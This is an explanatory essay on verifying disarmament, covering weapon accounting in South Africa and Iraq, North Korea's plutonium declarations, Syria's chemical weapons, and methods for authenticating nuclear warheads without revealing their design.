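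A state would find it hard to fake the isotopes in hundreds of tonnes of graphite, but it could demolish the reactor. Inspectors also cannot use the method to find out where the plutonium went. Its errors grow with the size of the programme. An error of 2% is 20 kg on 1,000 kg of plutonium, but on the 111.4 tons of American plutonium it would be 2.2 tons, enough for more than 500 bombs at Fetter's 4 kg each.

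South Africa had never built a plutonium-producing reactor, and it had dismantled and removed the high-enrichment section of the pilot plant before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors still made many measurements on samples of the enriched and depleted uranium the plant had produced. The plant had kept poor records of the depleted uranium, but the material was useful evidence because it was still available to measure.

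### What was left of the bombs

The uranium accounts could show that South Africa had handed over its bomb material, but not how many bombs it had made or whether someone had kept the non-nuclear parts. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March 1993. Officials finished six days later, the day before he revealed the programme.

Robert Kelley, an American weapon engineer then working for the IAEA, investigated the bombs. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a SIPRI paper with the same title as Fetter's study, he recalls that his part took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium accounts. The inspectors interviewed the people who had run the programme and compared Armscor's records of highly enriched uranium with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation. They concluded that all the uranium supplied for weapons had come back.

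Armscor's engineers had also kept log books of how they built each finished weapon. The inspectors compared the log books with handwritten lists of the parts removed from the deliverable bombs, and checked the identification numbers on surviving parts. Everything they could compare agreed. But Armscor had no dismantling records for its experimental devices or for the first bomb, which it had kept for a possible demonstration test. It also had not recorded the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because it considered this ordinary metal.

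South Africa let the inspectors visit every place they asked to see, including a disused coal mine where the first bomb had once been stored. But a visit may reveal little if the hosts are not ready to explain the site. In 1992, before the disclosure, inspectors acting on outside information had gone to Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert. They saw a metal building that their hosts described as a store and workshop, took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but in the 1970s it had dug two shafts at the range for that purpose. Inspectors returned after the disclosure and watched workers fill the shafts with sand and concrete.

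Kelley regrets that South Africa destroyed its weapons and most of its weapon records before the IAEA arrived, leaving inspectors with circumstantial evidence. But the inspectors themselves recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining parts and drawings that could reveal the design, and keep its archive records for three more months before destroying them too. Their reason was that anyone who obtained those papers could have used them to build a bomb. In the late 1990s, the IAEA also lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa, and Kelley says that when some of them turned up in 2008, they were shredded.

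### Iraq's secret destruction

Iraq had much less choice about disarming. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapon work and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and to let international teams destroy or remove them. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

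Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. In March 1992 it admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons, but it did not admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents until August 1995, after the official who had run its weapons programmes defected to Jordan.

UNSCOM then had to confirm the destruction of weapons that Iraq had blown up, buried or poured away years earlier. It did best with missiles. Iraq had imported 819 Scuds from the Soviet Union, and UNSCOM accounted for all but two by comparing import figures with records of use and excavated wreckage. The missiles were easier to account for because they were large and had serial numbers, and because the supplier had an independent count.

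Biological agents left much weaker evidence. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991. It had made the anthrax itself, so there was no supplier's count to check, and inspectors could not measure a liquid that had soaked into the ground twelve years before. In January 2003 Blix, who headed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had given little evidence of how much anthrax it had made and no convincing evidence of its destruction. He also described an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Those bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The next month Blix warned the Council against concluding that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he did not rule out the possibility.

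The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country with access to captured documents and detained scientists. It found some chemical munitions from before 1991 but no stockpiles. Its report of September 2004 concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological agents by the end of 1992. Even with the country under occupation, the group could not fully document the biological destruction, because Iraq had not made adequate records at the time.

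The nuclear inspectors had reached a firmer conclusion before the war. Kelley, who also worked in Iraq, says that their team had thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme, and that the Iraq Survey Group confirmed virtually all of the team's findings. He is defending his own team's work, but the Survey Group had no obvious interest in vindicating it. Nuclear work had left large buildings, specialised equipment and many documents. For example, the Iraqi programme's safety department had reported on fire protection at all the programme's sites, which helped inspectors map the whole programme.

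Inspectors destroyed useful evidence as well. They feared they might have to leave Iraq before they could make dangerous equipment harmless, so they destroyed it quickly and stopped tracking the remains, which then disappeared. Kelley recalls the embarrassment when inspectors asked about a building they had blown up and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was.

### Why governments believed South Africa

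South Africa's weapon records were incomplete too, yet governments largely accepted its account and let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection. Access does not explain why they treated South Africa differently from Iraq, because on paper inspectors had far more power in Iraq. They had the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time, whereas they were in South Africa by invitation and agreed not to ask about foreign suppliers or military delivery systems.

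Motive partly explains this. The chapter *I At Least Want to Be Guilty*, which draws on South African government and IAEA documents, accepts the conventional view that the end of apartheid was the immediate cause of South Africa's disarmament. South Africa's government wanted to end the country's isolation and had no plausible use for a hidden bomb. Iraq disarmed under sanctions and the threat of force, and had lied to inspectors for four years about its biological weapons. American officials could therefore see its cooperation in 2002 and 2003 as another deception. Kelley adds that American analysts started almost from scratch in 2002 and often reused intelligence from the 1980s about issues that inspectors had already resolved.

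South Africa also had better records of its highly enriched uranium, which mattered most because any leftover bomb parts were harmless without it. The uranium had left a trail through two organisations and an enrichment plant, while Iraq's anthrax had left no comparable trail.

Some invented probabilities show how prior suspicion and poor records combine. Suppose a state that secretly destroyed its weapons has a 90% chance of being unable to prove it, while a state that kept them can never prove destruction. If the state fails to produce proof, a government that was 80% sure of cheating should become 82% sure, and one that was 10% sure should become 11% sure. Neither opinion changes much because proof is likely to be missing in both cases. Now suppose instead that inspectors find extensive, consistent records, which an honest state has a 90% chance of producing and a cheat only 30%. The second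 government's suspicion should fall from 10% to under 4%, and the first's from 80% to 57%, which may still leave it unconvinced.

### Whether they could have waited

Kelley's first lesson from these cases is to avoid destroying evidence before a thorough analysis is possible. Following it in Iraq would not have hindered disarmament, because inspectors were already in the country with orders to destroy the same weapons that Iraq was destroying in secret. Iraq would have lost only the chance to conceal what it had built, and that concealment led to years of sanctions and suspicion.

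South Africa had better reasons to dismantle its bombs before inspection. It could not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-armed state, and inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons could not have watched the dismantling closely without learning how to build a bomb. De Klerk's government was also negotiating an end to white minority rule and could not be sure how long it would control the programme. But these reasons apply only to the bombs, not to the weapon documents. South Africa kept those for 18 months after the last uranium had gone back, and it could have locked the sensitive ones in a vault until inspectors with the right clearances had read them.

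The presidential initiatives are the best case for cutting first. If Bush had insisted on an agreed count of Soviet tactical warheads, negotiators would have had to take up a subject that earlier treaties had avoided, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months later. Soldiers in newly independent republics might still have been guarding thousands of warheads when the talks broke down. Once the warheads were safely in Russia, the United States and Russia could still have exchanged lists of serial numbers and let each other examine some of the warheads before dismantling them. Russia may have kept its own records of what it destroyed, but if it produced them now, outsiders would have few independent ways to check them, and no foreign supplier has a count to compare them with.

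## North Korea and Syria: whether to wait for a complete declaration

In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's first declaration of its nuclear material could not be right. The United States has since tried both postponing a full North Korean declaration and demanding one. In Syria in 2013, it helped remove declared chemical weapons without waiting to learn whether the declaration was complete.

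### The plutonium missing from the 1992 declaration

North Korea submitted its initial report to the IAEA on 4 May 1992, less than a month after its inspection agreement came into force. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in 1990, in a single operation, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. That is far too little for a bomb. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, promised a visiting American delegation that inspectors could see anything they liked, even facilities missing from the inventory.

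The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of radioactive residue from the laboratories that had handled it. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If r is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the years since separation are roughly:

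t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + r)

A ratio of 5% means about one year has passed, 10% about two years, and 16% about three. A single operation in 1990 should have produced plutonium of a single age. According to IPPNW (2023), a physicians' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, the IAEA concluded from differing amounts of americium that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which North Korea denied.

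The isotopes gave the age of each batch but not its size. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) reports that the IAEA could not tell whether the discrepancy was grams or kilograms. The paper uses intelligence as well as the inspectors' findings to estimate that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium. At Fetter's 4 kg per weapon, that would be enough for one to three bombs.

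Waste could have narrowed the range, because a separation plant produces more waste as it dissolves more fuel. The inspectors suspected that two undeclared sites at Yongbyon held such waste. They had briefly seen a building at one of them, and the North Koreans had covered and landscaped the other. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, Blix asked for samples. He later told the IAEA's governors that the North Koreans had replied that taking them on such a visit would not be "normal". On 9 February 1993 he formally requested access to both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American diplomats persuaded it to suspend its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

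North Korea destroyed another source of evidence in 1994, when it unloaded the reactor without preserving the record of where each fuel rod had been. Inspectors had wanted to measure rods from known positions in the core to find out whether operators had secretly replaced the fuel. Rods that had been there since the reactor started would have absorbed many more neutrons than rods installed in 1989.

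### Freezing production and postponing the accounts

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactor, its separation plant and the construction of two larger reactors, and would eventually dismantle them. An American-led consortium would build it two power reactors less convenient for making bombs, and would supply fuel oil in the meantime. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration before receiving the key nuclear components, but could wait until much of the first power reactor was finished.

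American negotiators had thus accepted an unresolved discrepancy of up to about 13 kg to stop a larger danger. By common estimates, the rods from the reactor held another 25 to 30 kg of plutonium that North Korea had not yet separated. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, the separation plant could extract 60 to 70 kg a year, so it might have processed those rods in about six months. Under the freeze, the rods stayed in IAEA-monitored storage for eight years. The small reactor could have produced roughly 6 kg more in each of those years, and the unfinished reactors far more.

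The freeze covered particular plants. North Korea had also promised to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment, a separate route to a bomb. In 2002 American officials accused it of pursuing enrichment in secret, and the United States and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras that December, expelled the inspectors and later separated the plutonium in the stored rods. The IAEA reported at the time that it still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration to the agency.

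The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* quotes President Bush as saying that the United States had honoured the agreement and North Korea had not. But a complete account of North Korea's plutonium in 1994 would not have revealed enrichment equipment that it acquired later. Wider inspection rights might have, although North Korea had just come close to leaving the treaty rather than open two waste sites. The freeze therefore delayed a much larger stock of plutonium but left a small one unexplained. Its main defect was that North Korea could undo it within months.

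### The 2008 declaration and the missing protocol

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. In 2007, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it agreed to disable its plants at Yongbyon and provide a complete and correct declaration of its nuclear programmes by the end of the year.

North Korea told the Americans that it had separated about 30 kg of plutonium and used 2 kg in its nuclear test. In January 2008 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, estimated that the test had used 5 kg and thought North Korea had produced more than 30 kg in total, the Global Security Newswire reported. The group's head, David Albright, called the 2 kg figure "the most puzzling thing in the entire declaration". If North Korea had understated the amount used by 3 kg, it had either separated more plutonium than it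 declared or had less left than it claimed.

North Korea delivered its formal declaration in June 2008, nearly six months late. It reportedly listed about 31 kg of separated plutonium, but it did not cover the country's weapons or uranium enrichment. North Korea had also handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records, on which American analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium.

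The parties still had to agree on how to check the declaration. American officials wanted inspectors to take samples and visit undeclared sites. In October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, saying the two sides had reached an understanding on these points. North Korea then said it had agreed only to document reviews, interviews and visits to Yongbyon. The talks ended in December without a written protocol.

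Sampling was the most important of these methods because the records came from the state under suspicion. Yongbyon's reactor had a graphite core, so inspectors could have used nuclear archaeology to check the 31 kg. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in April 2009. According to a 2022 IAEA report quoted in Hiroshima for Peace, the agency had not returned to Yongbyon since. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

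In return for US concessions, North Korea had taken equipment out of service and blown up the reactor's cooling tower. But it could repair or replace most of what it had disabled, and it resumed separating plutonium in 2009.

### A list of weapons or a list of targets

The argument over sequence returned after President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Kim promised to work towards complete denuclearisation but gave no timetable or definition. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went to Pyongyang in July, the North Korean foreign ministry complained of "gangster-like" demands that included a declaration and verification.

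Washington had a strong argument for a list. If North Korea dismantled a plant that made material for three bombs a year, American officials needed to know whether it had another that could make enough for ten before they could judge how much sanctions relief the step deserved. They also remembered that North Korea had left the most important facts out of its declarations in 1992 and 2008, then resisted the checks that might have exposed them.

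North Korean officials objected that a list of weapons and sites would be a list of targets, and Khrushchev had made much the same objection in 1961. North Korea and the United States were still formally at war, and outside analysts estimated that the North had only a few dozen warheads. According to Japanese press reports, Kim also told Pompeo that if he submitted a list before the two sides trusted each other, the Americans would call it false and demand another.

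He had reason to expect that. Suppose North Korea had 40 warheads and truthfully declared all 40, while American analysts thought it had 60. Its declaration would look like an attempt to hide 20. If it declared 60 to satisfy the analysts, it would later have to produce 20 weapons that did not exist. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had argued for years over troop numbers in a similar way, though they had far better information about each other.

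Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had visited Yongbyon several times, argued in November 2018 that demanding a full declaration at the start was a mistake. He expected any list to set off a dispute over its accuracy, and preferred to start with steps that reduced the threat, such as shutting down and dismantling the plutonium reactor. Kang Kyung-wha, South Korea's foreign minister, also suggested putting off the list. She wanted North Korea to close Yongbyon first, under verification, in return for an American declaration that the Korean War was over.

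Other proposals divided the declaration into stages. North Korea could first list the buildings at Yongbyon, which satellites had photographed for decades, then its other production plants, then its stocks of plutonium and uranium, and finally the locations of its warheads. Some researchers suggested that it could hand over the whole list in encrypted form and decrypt it piece by piece. A list of Yongbyon's buildings would give an attacker little new information, but American officials would also learn little from it about the rest of the programme. North Korea could also stop after the first stage and keep whatever it had received in return.

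American policy moved towards these ideas. Vice President Mike Pence said in November that the United States would not require a complete list before a second summit, though he wanted that summit to produce a plan for identifying weapons and sites. In January 2019 Stephen Biegun, the American envoy, said that the United States would need a comprehensive declaration "at some point". At the Hanoi summit in February, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its main economic sanctions. Trump refused, and said afterwards that American officials knew of sites besides Yongbyon.

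The demand for a list first had therefore weakened before the talks failed. Even so, the lack of an inventory made a bargain harder, because the two leaders had to decide what one site was worth without agreeing on how much of the programme it represented. A verified shutdown of Yongbyon would have stopped North Korea's main source of plutonium, but enrichment could have continued elsewhere. The shutdown would have been worth some sanctions relief, though probably not as much as Kim asked for. Because the talks failed, the United States got neither the shutdown nor the list.

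### Removing the chemicals Syria admitted to

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives a new member 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, its production plants and its general plan for destroying them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the stocks at declared sites against the declaration, then watch the state destroy those stocks. The Convention does not require inspectors to prove the declaration complete before destruction begins, and they can continue investigating possible omissions.

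Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta had killed about 1,400 people. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia and the United States worked out a plan under which President Bashar al-Assad would surrender his chemical weapons instead. His government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW set a timetable far shorter than the ten years the Convention had given its original members:

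| Step | Deadline | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Disable declared production equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
| Ship the most dangerous chemicals abroad | 31 December 2013 | June 2014 |
| Ship the other chemicals abroad | 5 February 2014 | 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy all the shipped chemicals | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

Syria missed most of the deadlines, but the last declared chemicals left the country nine months after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the middle of a civil war. The United States destroyed the most dangerous ones aboard a ship, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest.

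In April 2014, before the last shipment, the OPCW set up a team to examine gaps in Syria's declaration. Syria had amended the declaration 17 times by 2021, adding facilities and activities it had left out. An OPCW investigation found that the Syrian air force used sarin at Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017. On 4 April a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people. A joint inquiry by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed Assad's government and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile.

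Syrian forces also used chlorine, including at Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma that April. These attacks are weaker evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete, because chlorine has many lawful uses and states do not have to declare civilian supplies as weapons. Syria could have bought chlorine even after giving up all its sarin.

In 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria declared neither, and in April 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. Syria did not answer a proposal for talks in May 2021 until August, and then refused a visa to one of the inspectors, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

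### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fled in December 2024, and his successors invited the inspectors back. After his first visit, Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, spoke of "eleven years of obstruction" by Assad's government, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025).

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) says that Assad's government had declared 26 locations and that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 places since March 2025, and at least four looked as though Syria should have declared them. At that rate, 100 more visits would turn up about 20 such places, but the inspectors may well have started with the places most likely to have gone undeclared. Of 26 questions they had raised about the declaration since 2014, 19 were still open.

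Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at undeclared sites in the north, along the coast and in central Syria. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The American delegate to the Security Council described the munitions awaiting destruction as empty (UN, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The munitions are strong evidence that Assad concealed part of his programme, but they do not show how much filled ammunition he kept.

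The new government followed the Convention's usual sequence. In June it added the munitions to Syria's declaration, along with a production plant, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW's council approved the arrangements for inspection and destruction in July and restored Syria's voting rights. In August inspectors checked the inventory and watched Syrian workers destroy 42 aerial bombs. The process took about three months from discovery to destruction, even though the overall declaration remained incomplete.

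On 24 November Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told the OPCW's members that a team had identified more equipment earlier that month that it believed had served to make or use chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October, but its foreign minister said the old government had hidden or destroyed other records (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

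Some of the physical evidence is also gone. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could account for them. After Assad fell, Israel bombed sites where it believed chemical weapons remained. The bombing may have kept weapons from armed groups, but nobody counted what it destroyed, so inspectors may face the same problem they had when Iraq destroyed weapons in secret. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe his country could ever produce a fully accurate declaration.

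### What the two governments could still use

Removing Syria's declared stock was clearly better than waiting for a complete declaration, which Assad never gave in eleven years. If the OPCW had waited, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals would have stayed in a country where several armies, including the Islamic State group, were fighting over territory.

The small part that remained was still deadly. If Assad had kept back only 1% as much as he declared, he would have had 13 tonnes, enough to fill 43 bombs at an assumed 300 kg per bomb. The inspectors could vouch only for the removal of declared weapons, but in July 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry said that the United States had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out of Syria.

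No rival had reduced its own arsenal in exchange for Syria's, so the hidden stock did not upset a balance between two disarming states, as a hidden stock might have between Washington and Moscow. The United States gave up an air strike but kept the ability to carry one out later, and it bombed Syria after the chemical attacks of 2017 and 2018. Syrian civilians, who had no part in the agreement, were the most exposed to an error in the declaration.

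In North Korea, as in Syria, the United States accepted an incomplete account so that it could deal with the larger danger from what had been declared, but the material stayed in the country. When the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea still had the fuel frozen under the agreement, as well as any plutonium it had hidden before 1992. Assad no longer had the chemicals he had shipped abroad when he broke his promises, so he had to use what he had concealed, make more or turn to chlorine.

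## Confirming that a warhead is real without revealing its design

New START inspectors counted the covered objects on a missile and treated each as a warhead. This was a fairly safe assumption, since a state has little reason to mount dummies on missiles it relies on to deter an attack. In a storage bunker, inspectors would find sealed containers, and the state could put dummies in some of them.

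Suppose a state hides 200 of its 1,000 warheads. If it declares only 800, a rival whose intelligence services estimate that it has about 1,000 will want to know where the rest are. If it also declares 200 dummies, its declaration will match the estimate, and it can later scrap the dummies in front of inspectors and keep the 200 hidden warheads. To prevent this, inspectors have to authenticate warheads, which means accepting real ones and rejecting everything else.

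The plutonium and uranium in a warhead emit gamma rays at energies specific to each isotope, and plutonium also emits neutrons. A detector good enough to recognise weapon material from this radiation can also measure the material's isotopic composition and help an analyst estimate how much there is. Nuclear-armed states treat these facts as military secrets and fear that sharing them could weaken deterrence, as *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains. Many experts also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids such disclosure.

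### A gamma-ray detector on a Soviet cruiser

On 5 July 1989, American physicists placed a gamma-ray detector on a missile launcher aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, in the Black Sea off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Moscow wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships, while Washington argued that nobody could verify such a limit. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) describes the test as the first time either government had knowingly let outsiders bring a detector of this quality so close to a warhead.

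The detector recorded 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty launcher beside it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The gamma rays included some at the energies emitted by uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, estimated that a ten-minute measurement could identify both isotopes from 4 metres above the warhead, but could identify the uranium from no more than 1.5 metres to the side. A Soviet helicopter with neutron detectors detected the warhead from as far as 76 metres, but a Soviet landing ship with a large array of gamma-ray detectors sailed past the cruiser without detecting the warhead.

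The Americans then tested how much of the design they could work out from the measurements. They built models of the warhead and adjusted the thickness of each layer to fit them. Many combinations of thicknesses fitted, with between 3 and 6 kg of plutonium, because a change in one layer could offset a change in another. They concluded that measurements lasting less than an hour from a few positions could not reveal sensitive design details.

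But they did learn several things that a government might want to keep secret. The plutonium was about 96% plutonium-239, and there was almost no heavy metal outside the uranium. They also found signs of uranium-232, which does not occur in nature, so the Soviet Union must have made some of its weapon uranium from recycled reactor fuel. Inspectors with more time and access to every side of a warhead would presumably learn more.

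A layer of tungsten inside the launcher could also have hidden the warhead from the detector by blocking the warhead's gamma rays, although inspectors could have discovered the tungsten by shining their own gamma rays through the launcher. An inspector who is told that a container is empty therefore has to check for shielding as well as radiation.

### Testing for plutonium or for a match

Inspectors can authenticate a warhead by checking its attributes, which are agreed properties that any warhead of that kind should have. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on this approach under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the aim was to let Russia and the United States place material from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified forms. The agency's normal inspections were unsuitable because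 inspectors would have measured the material directly.

Russian scientists built a system for the initiative with American support. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, list its three tests:

- The item contains plutonium.
- It contains more than 2 kg of plutonium.
- Its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in plutonium made for weapons.

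A cheating state could pass all three with a 2.1 kg lump of weapon plutonium in a can. Making 200 such dummies would take 420 kg, less than 0.4% of the plutonium that the United States has produced or acquired. The threshold could also exclude real weapons, because the United States has disclosed only that each of its plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, contains at least 500 grams.

Checking more attributes would make dummies harder to build. In August 2000, American experts at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a system that checked six, including the plutonium's age, symmetry and absence of oxide. But inspectors might still misjudge an item if they do not know its internal layout. For example, a weak gamma signal could come from a small amount of plutonium or from a larger amount behind thicker shielding. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche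 and Kirchner, 2014) examines this limitation.

The Russian system was unfinished when the Trilateral Initiative ended. New governments had taken office in Russia and the United States, and they decided to "call it a success, and walk away", in Shea's words. Russian and American engineers completed the system under a separate agreement and demonstrated it at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre, in June 2009. They used several kilograms of plutonium reference material rather than a warhead. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the initiative's draft verification agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

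Under the alternative approach, inspectors compare each item's signature with a template, the recorded signature of a warhead they already believe to be genuine. They need to know only whether the signatures match, not how much plutonium the warhead contains. A lump of plutonium that passed the three Russian tests would probably fail this comparison, because its radiation would not have travelled through the same layers of metal and explosive.

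A template can be quite crude. The one used by TRIS, an American system, consists of 16 gamma-ray counts, each for a different range of energies (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). TRIS grew out of equipment that Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in containers. In tests there, TRIS reliably identified several types of weapons and components. Another American system distinguished 16 types in a blind experiment, but it did not conceal the data.

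Template systems have performed well on real weapons in trials run by the country that owned the weapons. Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that these systems suit a treaty under which inspectors measure many items of the same type, and that they are harder to cheat than attribute systems. However, the stored template is secret, and both sides have to protect it between inspections.

### How each side can trust an information barrier

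Both approaches normally need an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. A detector inside a closed unit records the object's radiation. A processor then calculates the relevant properties, compares them with the thresholds or the template, and lights a green or red lamp for the inspector.

The host worries that the equipment might leak the full measurement, perhaps through a radio signal or an unnoticed flaw. The inspector worries that a hidden program might light the green lamp whenever the host wants. Each side therefore has reason to distrust equipment supplied by the other. Inspectors could take the unit apart to look for a hidden program, but once it has measured a real warhead it may contain secrets, so the host will not let them take it home.

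They can instead take apart units that have never measured a warhead. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and three others to dismantle. If the host has tampered with all ten, they are certain to discover it, provided they can recognise tampering when they see it. The host's best choice is to tamper with two. Its chance of having a doctored unit in use and three clean ones on the workbench is then:

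(2/10) × C(8, 3) / C(9, 3) = 13%

American engineers applied a similar idea between 2005 and 2008, when they built an attribute system from commercial parts, using blind purchases and random selection. Inspectors can also test a barrier on unclassified material whose properties they know. Such a test should reveal a faulty detector, but it may miss a hidden program that stays inactive until the host sends it a signal.

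Britain and Norway tried to build trust by designing an information barrier together. Hoibraten (2011) calls their project the first collaboration on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without them. In exercises in December 2008 and June 2009, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the visiting inspector. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), the second exercise, at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway, included the first field test of two prototype barriers.

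The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt and sodium in place of plutonium, which let the two countries discuss every measurement openly. But the test showed little about how well the barrier would identify weapon plutonium, because cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays at widely separated energies, whereas plutonium emits many weaker ones, some close together in energy. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* describes how the partners later developed the barrier to test whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold.

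The people involved can also lose trust in one another. In a British–American dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, the participants' confidence was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Real inspectors and hosts, with their countries' security at stake, would probably be quicker to suspect each other.

More countries have since joined this work through the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which includes states with and without nuclear weapons. In its first phase, the partnership set up groups on verification objectives, on-site inspections and technical problems. Participants in one of its exercises concluded that information barriers and existing inspection methods "should make possible" multinational monitoring of dismantlement, although "tough challenges remain"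 (IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*). They reached this judgement by walking through the procedures, so whether it holds depends on how well the instruments would work on real warheads.

### Comparing two warheads without recording either

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without an information barrier. They adapted an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

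They explained it with marbles. Peggy has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove to Victor that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She privately puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Victor decides which bucket goes with which cup, Peggy pours each cup into its bucket, and he counts 100 marbles both times. If the cups had held 30 and 40, Peggy would have needed buckets of 70 and 60 to make both totals 100, and half the time Victor would have matched them wrongly and counted 90 and 110.

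For warheads, the marbles are neutrons. The inspectors shine a beam through the warhead at a row of detectors, and the pattern of neutrons that gets through would normally form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host loads the detectors beforehand with the complement of that image. The procedure has five steps:

1. Both sides agree on the total that each detector would record if nothing stood in the beam.
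2. In private, the host exposes the detectors to enough neutrons to make up for those that a genuine warhead will block.
3. The inspectors choose the angle of the warhead and the energy of the beam, then decide at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test.
4. Both sides watch the neutron source to confirm that it delivers the agreed dose.
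5. They read the detectors. If both warheads are genuine, every detector should show the agreed total.

For example, a detector might have an agreed total of 5,000 counts, and at its position a genuine warhead might let 1,500 counts through and a dummy 1,800. An honest host preloads the detector with 3,500 counts. A cheating host preloads another detector with 3,200 to suit the dummy, and hopes that the inspectors use it with the dummy.

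| Object in the beam | Preload | Counts through the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead, honest preload | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Dummy, honest preload | 3,500 | 1,800 | 5,300 |
| Dummy, preload made for it | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 |
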